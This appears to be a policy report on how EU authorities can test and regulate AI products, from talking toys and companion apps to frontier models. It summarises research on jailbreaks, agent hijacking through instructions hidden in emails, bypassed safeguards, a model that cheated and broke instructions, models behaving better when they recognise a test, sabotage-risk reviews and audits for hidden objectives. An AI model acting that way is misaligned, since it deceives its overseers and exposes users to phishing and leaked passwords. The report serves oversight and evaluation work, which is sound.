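### Comparing products to find the source of a fault

An inspector who wants to trace a fault must first find out which model the bear uses. Asking the bear is unreliable, because language models often misidentify themselves. The authority can demand the information from the toy company, or use its consumer-law powers to ask the developer or a payment company.

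The authority can then compare the bear with the same model on the developer's API, without the toy company's instructions and filters. It can also compare toys from several companies that use the same model. If they all fail on the same questions, the model is probably the cause, though the companies may have bought the same faulty software from one intermediary. Occasionally the inspector can keep the toy and change the model. The American testers did this with Kumma, which gave detailed instructions for lighting a match only after they had switched its model. This suggests the model made a difference, but a few conversations aren't enough to prove it.

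Suppose an inspector asks the bear 100 questions that a six-year-old might ask about matches, knives and tablets, and it answers 31 of them dangerously. The inspector then asks the model the same questions through the API in several ways, and finally asks another company's toy. The table shows invented results for two possible explanations.

| What the inspector tests | Dangerous answers if the toy maker is at fault | Dangerous answers if the model is at fault |
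|---|---|---|
| The bear | 31 | 31 |
| The API with no instructions | 64 | 64 |
| The API with a note that the user is six | 2 | 29 |
| The API with the bear's own instructions | 30 | 32 |
| Another company's toy on the same model | 3 | 27 |

Under both explanations, the model does badly when tested through the API with no instructions, because nothing in the input indicates that the user is a child. Telling an adult how to strike a match is harmless, so an inspector who stopped testing at this point would blame the model unfairly.

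The note about the user's age helps distinguish between the two explanations. In the middle column, the note nearly eliminates the dangerous answers, so the model can protect a child when told the user is one. The dangerous answers return when the bear's own instructions are added. The authority can demand those instructions once its covert tests are over, and might find that they describe the bear as a best friend who always answers and never mention the child's age. In the right-hand column, the model gives dangerous answers even when told the user is six, and a second toy has the same weakness. The authority would then have good reason to look at every toy that uses the model.

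Real results would often be less clear. If the note reduced the dangerous answers from 64 to 14, the toy maker could have prevented most of them and the developer some of the rest. The API also doesn't quite give access to the bare model, because the developer may filter its traffic or may have given the toy company an adapted version. The comparison shows what changes the answers, but not who had a duty to change them. OpenAI, for instance, could point to its ban on users under 13 and argue that a toy for three-year-olds should never have used its model. Under the AI Act, the toy company is the provider of the bear whichever explanation is correct.

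This experiment would probably cost less than the bear. Even if the authority traced the fault to the model, it would learn how the model talks to children about matches, but very little about whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

### What outside evaluators measure on public models

Independent organisations routinely measure frontier models, mostly with access that anyone can buy. Their work is the best evidence that outsiders can learn about the larger risks.

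METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would take, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and double about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

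Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses scores from its own tests and scores that others have published, so it needs little beyond API access. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. A few days later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for people choosing between them, ranked the same two models first and second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It tests models through their APIs, although developers sometimes give it access shortly before a release.

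None of these organisations needed a developer's weights or training records to reach these conclusions, and the agreement between Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis is reassuring. Outsiders can measure an ability because a product can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. If a model completes a day's worth of programming work and the program runs, the model can program. The main exception is a model that was trained on the answers, so evaluators keep some tests private.

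A failed test is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one, since another tester with better instructions or tools might have succeeded. Scores from outside testers are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the model's abilities. They also describe general abilities, so a high score in programming is only indirect evidence of danger.

A small state can get much of this work for free. Latvia's consumer authority doesn't have to measure a model's time horizon when METR publishes it. If the authority wanted to check a result, it could buy API access openly, without any special power.

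### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm

Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Testers can learn much more from outside about some of these risks than others, and the first, which covers weapons, is probably the hardest to assess this way.

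A tester with a public account can find out whether a product refuses dangerous questions. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were accurate, so a detailed but useless answer also counted against the model.

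When a product refuses, the tester learns almost nothing about what the model knows. Ordinary science tests give some indication of this. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%. But a model can know a lot of biology and still guide an amateur badly in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical.

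Researchers can measure the danger more directly by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet. The extra ability the model gives its users is called uplift. The participants need a version that doesn't refuse, so the developer of a closed model has to cooperate. These studies have no settled method, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027. Judging whether an answer about a nuclear weapon is correct can also require classified knowledge that toy inspectors won't have.

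### Cyber offence

Offensive cyber ability is easier to judge, because an attack on a test network either works or fails. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

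In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did so in none, though its safeguards never prevented it from trying.

The institutes could make this comparison only because they tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards off. With the public versions, a classifier might have stopped the attack at step three, and a tester could have mistaken a blocked model for a weak one. An undercover inspector might not get access to the models at all. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. An inspector could usefully test whether an invented company can register, but this would test the account rules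 rather than the model.

Safeguards are well suited to outside testing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison deserves some caution, but any government laboratory could repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

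Even a test on the simulated network doesn't show how often criminals succeed with a model in practice, because the network has no defenders and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. To learn that, an authority would need the developer's records of misuse.

### Loss of control

The Code's third risk is that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Outsiders can look for warning signs by giving a model tools and a task and checking whether it follows its instructions. The security company Irregular did this with GLM-5.3 and found that the model violated instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A market surveillance authority could run similar tests on an office assistant that reads email and makes bookings.

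In this case the model's behaviour may hide more than the filters do. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and this recognition is harder to spot because many chatbots show users at most a summary of the model's reasoning. A customer also cannot create the situation that worries people most, in which many copies of a model work inside the developer's systems with access to its code. Whether staff could stop those copies depends on the company's monitoring and permissions. The break-ins of 2026 became public because the developers disclosed them.

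Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model undermines the people or work it is supposed to serve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument using unredacted drafts and other unpublished material. METR (2026) again received an unredacted report when it reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6. A tester with only a subscription could have found a counterexample, such as a model that secretly deleted files, but could not have assessed Anthropic's reasons for expecting none.

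### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is in some ways the best suited of the four risks to outside testing, because its effect is on people, whom researchers can recruit. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

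Manipulation usually involves deception or pressure, so an ability to persuade is not enough to show it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point over eight weeks, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

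The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. AI can be very persuasive when someone chooses to discuss a subject with it, but apparently much less so when it inserts remarks about that subject into other conversations. The covert result is good news for anyone worried about secretly partisan chatbots, although one point could decide a close referendum and eight weeks is a short time compared with years of daily use.

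In the covert experiment, the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue for. The result therefore shows what a chatbot can do when somebody sets it up this way, but it isn't evidence of whether a company is doing so. To investigate that, an authority could ask the company's product about many political subjects, as the Dutch tests of voting advice did, and look for a consistent lean. If the product refuses to discuss politics, a customer can't see how persuasive the model is, but a political party or company that builds its own chatbot on the API might not meet the same refusal.

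Some evidence remains inside the company. Its instructions and experiments would show whether it intended to influence people, and its usage records would show whether conversations became more insistent with users who seemed lonely or undecided. An authority also can't covertly manipulate thousands of citizens for months as a test, at least not without the consent and ethical review that university researchers need.

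### Open weights as the exception

A tester who downloads a model's weights has a stable copy of the model with no system-level filter. The tester can ask it a million questions without anyone noticing, read its internal activations, or retrain it to remove its refusals and see how it answers without them.

CAISI has used open weights to evaluate several Chinese models. The table lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models, including one it conducted jointly with UK AISI.

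| Models and date | Design | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks; R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests with a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | 56.2% on a software benchmark, against 63.0% for GPT-5 |
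| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | About eight months behind the frontier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosted version, because the weights were not yet due; a small selection of cyber tests | 32% on the browser-engine test; one complete network attack in ten attempts |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusal training. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in a simulation.

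Results don't carry over from one open model to the next. In 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. Results may not carry over between languages either. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an official who tested it only in English would have thought it fairly uncensored.

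To combine different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model i a capability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task j a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results. On the scale it publishes, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

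DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used both public and private tests and put the gap at eight months. CAISI is in an awkward position to judge this, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and the US commerce secretary responded to its first DeepSeek evaluation by saying "American AI dominates". But it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Another country with enough computing power could download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

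A tester who has the model itself can test it directly, but has to guess how products built on it behave. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also left the model's refusal training in place. Its safeguard results therefore show the minimum amount of harmful help a determined user could get, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

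A government can also learn about closed models by testing open ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber abilities the best closed models had about half a year earlier. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model from the autumn matched a closed one from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest network. A government can therefore download this autumn's best open model and test it without filters to learn roughly what closed models could do last spring. This would not reveal the closed models' character, because two models that are equally good at breaking into networks may differ completely in how readily they do it.

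### The dispute over black-box access

Before most of these models existed, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can miss whole classes of failure and can seldom explain the failures they find. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights, which would allow stronger attacks and retraining, and to "outside-the-box" information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

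*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access failed. This is limited evidence that API access isn't enough to find such an aim, because it comes from one experiment with four teams, and the training data alone gave the successful teams a considerable advantage.

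In a larger experiment, *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions did not reveal. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that generated many varied prompts. However, the models lacked the filters and account rules of a commercial chatbot.

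The 2024 argument has held up well for explaining a model's behavior and ruling things out, but less well as a general ranking of methods. An auditor with the weights still has to know what to look for, and may find it sooner by asking the model well-chosen questions. But *AuditBench* doesn't help with outside-the-box information, such as how many researchers a developer employs or what it is training next, because prompting a model can't reveal it.

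### What no product test reaches

An authority that buys products can't test unreleased models, watch how a developer uses models internally, or read its training records. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of what those records contain. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing figures, surveys, training compute and performance data on released and unreleased models.

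METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the central measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

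An outsider could have noticed that released models' scores were rising faster than before, but internal records helped METR investigate why. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. From the scores alone, an outsider could not have separated AI assistance from extra computers or more staff.

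Internal access also let METR check Anthropic against its own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An earlier review in the series, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, lists the kinds of evidence used for such a judgement, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models, none of which an authority can get by buying the product.

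Access of this kind has weaknesses. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and it depended on the company for data. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them.

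Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

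## From a finding to a remedy

An authority that has proved a fault still has to get it corrected. Safety inspectors do this routinely with ordinary toys. In one EU-wide campaign, a Spanish laboratory tested 89 activity toys, such as swings and indoor climbing frames. Only 15 met the safety requirements, according to BAVG, the Austrian consumer health authority, which took part in the campaign with Austrian customs. Many of the others were unstable or had gaps that could trap a child's head, neck or fingers.

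The authorities recalled 20 products, withdrew eight from the market and banned sales of another eight. A recall aims to get back products that customers already have, whereas a withdrawal stops those still on their way to customers. The authorities also asked the makers of three products to change them and required warnings on three more. BAVG lists measures for 42 products, although 74 failed, so a failed test evidently doesn't always lead to one of these measures. Only 8% of the toys bought online passed, compared with 37% of those from shops, which is discouraging because many AI toys are sold online.

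### How an authority orders a correction

For the talking bear, the authority would follow the same general route, set out in Articles 16 to 20 of Regulation 2019/1020 on EUR-Lex. It would first assess the risk, considering the nature and likelihood of the hazard. It could not call the risk serious merely because other talking toys are safer. Comparing the bear with rival toys may help to trace the fault, but the authority would still have to estimate how often the bear endangers a child.

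After the company has had a chance to reply, the authority sets a deadline for corrective action. It can require the company to make the bear safe, stop selling it, recall it, or destroy or disable it. It can also require warnings or set conditions for further sales, but only if the bear is dangerous in certain circumstances or to certain users. For example, if the bear gives dangerous answers only after half an hour of conversation, the authority might allow sales to continue if the bear ends each conversation after ten minutes. A printed warning would do little to protect a three-year-old who can't read.

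If the company fails to act, the authority must ensure that the bear is withdrawn, recalled, banned or restricted. When the risk is serious and extends beyond one country, the authority must notify the Commission immediately through the rapid alert system. It must also report serious risks that a company has dealt with voluntarily, so inspectors elsewhere should still learn about a case settled quietly with one importer.

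### The procedure under the AI Act

The AI Act has its own procedure for AI systems that present a risk. Suppose a small Portuguese firm sells a companion app built on an open-weight model. Latvian officials find that the app never discloses that it is an AI, and that it tells lonely users it is a real person who will be hurt if they leave. The missing disclosure breaches the Act's transparency rules, and the officials have good reason to think the app endangers users' health.

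Article 79, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires the Latvian authority to pay particular attention to vulnerable groups when it evaluates the app's compliance with the Act. If the authority confirms the breach, it orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the app. The firm must correct the fault everywhere in the EU, even though the authority tested the app only in Latvian.

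If the firm does nothing, the authority restricts or bans the app in Latvia and notifies the Commission and the other member states. It must explain what is wrong, describe the app's origin and supply chain, and include the firm's arguments. If neither the Commission nor any other national authority objects, the law treats the Latvian measure as justified, and every national authority must restrict the app on its own market.

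If somebody objects, the Commission consults the Latvian authority and the firm, then decides who is right. The European Commission's *Article 81* page gives the deadlines for this decision, which run from the Latvian notification.

| Stage | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's chance to reply | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | The same |
| Corrective action | Within 15 working days at most | The same |
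| Objections from other authorities or the Commission | Within three months | Within 30 days |
| Commission's decision in a dispute | Within six months | Within 60 days |

An undisputed case could therefore take about four months from the Latvians' first letter to an EU-wide ban, and a disputed one could take more than seven. The Latvian ban applies in the meantime, so the delay mostly affects users in other countries.

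This procedure gives a small authority considerable influence. If nobody objects, a finding by a few officials in Riga can bind 26 other countries, including countries whose authorities have never tested a chatbot. This also gives every other authority a reason to check the Latvian evidence, and they would probably object to a badly documented test.

Two related procedures will become more useful once the requirements for high-risk systems apply. Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE mark or declaration of conformity, which an inspector can prove without running the system.

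### The doll that Germany banned

In February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned a doll called My Friend Cayla. The doll recorded children's questions and used the internet to answer them. Its Bluetooth connection was unprotected, so a stranger nearby could connect a phone to the doll and listen or talk to a child.

German law prohibited both selling and owning transmitters that were disguised as everyday objects and could secretly record people. The regulator had the doll removed from shops and told parents to destroy any they had at home, although it did not plan to pursue the parents.

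The Cayla case was easier than a case involving the talking bear would be. Every Cayla doll had the same fault in its connection, so the regulator did not have to judge the doll's answers or estimate how often it gave bad ones. The law was also unusually strict, since ordinary product law doesn't make a customer's purchase illegal. Even so, the regulator had to rely on parents to get rid of the dolls.

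The same regulator may soon have to deal with chatbots. A German bill from February 2026 would make it a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### What recall means for AI

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system to include taking it out of service or disabling it, so the product doesn't have to be returned to the company. However, the definition refers to systems supplied to deployers, and a parent who buys a bear isn't a deployer, so on a literal reading it would not cover bears already sold to families. An authority could avoid this problem by using the general Regulation, under which a recall applies to products that have reached the end user.

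A recall of a hosted chatbot can be almost immediate. The company can switch the chatbot off, add a filter or return to an earlier model, and every user gets the change at once, which isn't possible with a product like a kettle. But the company can undo the correction just as easily, perhaps by accident when it installs a new model three months later. An authority should therefore retest the chatbot after major updates instead of closing the file as soon as the fault disappears.

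A foreign company might ignore the order. If the risk is serious and no other effective means is available, Article 14(4)(k) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets an authority demand the removal of online content about the product or a warning to users. If that fails, it can require service providers to restrict access to the website or app. A determined user could still bypass the block, but most parents and lonely teenagers probably wouldn't try.

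A full recall of a talking teddy bear is slow because many customers never hear of it or don't bother to send the toy back. But if the bear's software runs on a server, the company could change its instructions overnight and correct every bear already sold, or disconnect the server so that the bears no longer talk. Both remedies require somebody to find the company. Nobody could identify the maker of the toy in the BBC's test, so the authority could do little except stop sales and warn parents.

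Customs officers must also stop a shipment of toys at the border if they have reason to believe that it breaks EU rules or presents a serious risk. If the market surveillance authority does not ask them within four working days to keep holding the shipment, they must release it, provided it meets the other import requirements. There is no equivalent border check for a chatbot that runs on servers outside the EU.

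Published model weights are the hardest to recall. The developer can delete them from its website, and an authority might get a hosting platform to do the same, but neither can delete the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. An authority would have to act against each product that uses the weights. That might work for companion apps in the main app stores, but not for someone running the model on a computer at home.

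### Commitments and fines from the AI Office

Articles 75a to 75d of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, govern cases against products in the AI Office's remit, such as ChatGPT. The office must tell the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering before it decides that there has been a breach. It can then order the company to comply within a reasonable period, and must publish the decision and the company's name.

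The company can try to avoid this by offering commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if it gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the facts change materially. Replacing the model in a chatbot may count as a material change, though the company would presumably argue that the new model is only an update. A careful commitment would set a standard for the chatbot's behaviour, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers, and require a new test with each model.

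Commitments can correct a fault sooner than years of litigation would, but they leave no ruling for the next authority to cite, as in the Italian case against DeepSeek.

Under Article 99, most breaches carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for most breaches.

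The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties on a company that refuses to answer a formal demand, blocks an inspection, ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. The limit is 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, this is about €1.4 million a day. When an authority needs a fix within days, such as switching on a filter, daily penalties may be more useful than a large fine two years later.

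National authorities impose the fines on companies they supervise, under national rules within the Act's limits. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If the Portuguese firm has a turnover of €200,000, it could pay at most €6,000 for failing to disclose that its app is an AI. The firm would probably worry more about losing its place in the app stores.

### Correcting the product without correcting the model

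Suppose the toy company adds a filter that blocks any mention of matches, and the bear passes a new test. This may well be enough legally, because the company must ensure that the bear no longer presents a risk but can choose how. The model can still write the same answer, but the filter keeps children with this bear from hearing it.

In the American tests, one toy's filters became less reliable in longer conversations, so the retest should include long conversations. It should also include questions that never use the word "matches", because if the company has merely blocked the phrases in the authority's log, the bear may still explain how to use a lighter. An authority could ask the toy company what it changed.

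The toy company must correct all the affected systems it sells in the EU, but it cannot make competitors correct toys that use the same model. The duty to describe a product's supply chain could help here. If Latvia names the model inside the bear in its notification, inspectors in the 26 other EU countries will know which toys to buy next. Each country would still need to prove a fault in the toy it tests.

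Acting against the model itself is much harder. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, but mainly when the provider has broken its duties or an evaluation has revealed a serious systemic risk. A model that tells six-year-olds how to light matches probably meets neither condition. Its developer could fairly say that protecting children is the toy company's job.

The toy company can also complain to the Commission about the developer. The Commission has opened a channel for companies that build on others' models and believe the developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity is inadequate, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That might help a toy company whose supplier never explained the model's weaknesses, though a company may be reluctant to complain about a developer that rents it a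 model.

Developers sometimes act without an order. After the American toy tests of 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models because the toymaker had broken OpenAI's rules. The suspension was quick and put pressure on the one company that had failed the test, but it did not require OpenAI to change the model.

Whether a remedy reaches the model therefore depends largely on the developer. If the developer retrains the model because of a finding about a toy bear, every product that uses the new version may improve. If the developer instead adds a filter for one customer or stops supplying that customer, the model's risks remain.

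### Authorities, staff and laboratories

Member states had to name their authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both a market surveillance authority and the authority that supervises testing bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had named none. Austria was one of the six, although its toy inspectors could get a dangerous swing taken off the market.

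Other counts are quite different because they measure other things. The European Parliamentary Research Service found in March 2026 that the European Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries. On the Commission's page, three of the eight were still awaiting final national approval. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that all member states had complied, and says its total may include financial regulators, data protection authorities and electoral bodies. That total doesn't show how many of the authorities employ anyone who can test a chatbot.

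In Denmark, for example, a parent with a complaint about a chatbot would struggle to know where to send it. The Future of Life Institute lists a Danish law that named three authorities from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. Both could be right if the law covers only some of the Act's rules.

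The Future of Life Institute's overview gives no staff numbers or budgets. Article 70 requires each country to provide adequate money, equipment and staff, including people with an in-depth understanding of AI, but sets no minimum. Each country must report on these resources to the Commission every two years.

The figures for the AI Office are clearer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. By late September, its AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The July amendment entitles the office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

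Even a small staff can start a case quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Reading the replies, evaluating models and supervising the largest chatbots will take much longer. In November, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up those requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their own evaluations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

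An authority without a laboratory should be able to get help from a Union AI testing support structure. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one, which is to test products for authorities, advise them and develop new methods. Similar facilities already exist for other products. They work only for public bodies, which reduces the risk that a laboratory will be lenient with a manufacturer that pays it. Their services are not necessarily free, although the EU may fund them. Member states may also have to pay for help from the scientific panel's experts.

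### What a chatbot test costs

The staff time needed to test one chatbot is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose an authority wants to ask a chatbot 1,500 separate questions in one language, through ordinary customer accounts. It writes 3,000 questions and keeps half for a retest. Officials spend two minutes entering each question by hand and recording the exchange, and two people each spend a minute grading the answer.

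| Task | Amount of work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | 3,000 questions at three minutes each | 150 |
| First test, with grading | 1,500 questions | 100 |
| Repeating suspicious answers | 30 questions, 20 times each | 40 |
| Retest after a correction | The other 1,500 questions | 100 |
| Planning, legal work and report | Two weeks for one official | 80 |
| Total | 3,600 prompts | 470 |

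At €50 an hour including overheads, which is probably high for Latvia and low for Luxembourg, the work costs €23,500. Ten accounts at €20 a month for three months add €600. The total is about €24,000, and the work takes one person three months. Two full-time testers could examine six or seven products a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the kind of conversation. If the fault appears only late in a conversation, the authority might need 1,500 conversations of 50 exchanges each to set the same limit on the failure rate. At four minutes per exchange, that would take 5,000 hours and cost €250,000. A hundred such conversations would cost about €17,000, but even if none showed the fault, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Software could do much of the typing and a language model could do the first round of grading, though the company might notice that its ten new customers are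 active around the clock.

These figures don't include the psychologist who explains why an answer harms children or the lawyers who defend the finding in court. In a dispute with a large developer, the lawyers could easily cost more than the test.

Member states may let authorities reclaim all their costs, including the cost of testing, from a company whose product breaks the rules. If the Portuguese firm had to pay €24,000 for the test, that would be four times the maximum fine of €6,000. But an authority can't recover the cost of a test that finds no violation, so it still needs its own budget.

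### Whether small states can do this work

A test costs €24,000, so money is not a convincing reason for a small EU country to leave chatbots untested. It is harder to find people who can write genuinely different questions, work out what a clean result means, recognise when a product has changed during the test, and explain all this to a judge. People with these skills can usually earn more at a technology company. Even the AI Office, which has the backing of the whole EU, has only a few dozen staff for its safety work.

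Testing chatbots is also only a small part of what the Act requires of national authorities. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* page lists 88 responsibilities at national level, including 55 categories of enforcement activity. A Latvian government report proposed dividing market surveillance among 12 to 14 authorities. That makes sense for legal expertise, since a medicines inspector knows more about medical devices than a communications regulator does. But if each authority had to hire its own AI specialist, most would probably end up without one.

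Sceptics could add that a weak test may be worse than none. A small authority might accuse a company on the basis of 20 badly chosen questions, lose in court and discourage other authorities from trying. Or it might find nothing and leave parents thinking a toy is safe.

These objections are strongest for the larger risks of frontier models. No consumer authority will measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would waste money for 27 of them to try. Small countries can use published evaluations for that and leave the rest to the AI Office.

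The objections are weaker for talking toys, companion apps and false advertising. To test these, officials mostly need to know what children and lonely adults say, what the law requires and how to keep a good record. The consumer groups that tested AI toys in the United States had no privileged access to the models, but their tests still led companies to change or remove products. A national authority can run similar tests in a language that laboratories in California are unlikely to cover, and can then use powers that consumer groups don't have.

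A country like Latvia may do best with a single team of two or three testers that all its authorities share. The team could borrow its methods from a larger country or a Union testing structure and spend its time on questions specific to Latvia. Lithuania and Estonia could run the same test in their own languages, and since authorities may use each other's evidence, each country would get the results of three tests while running only one.
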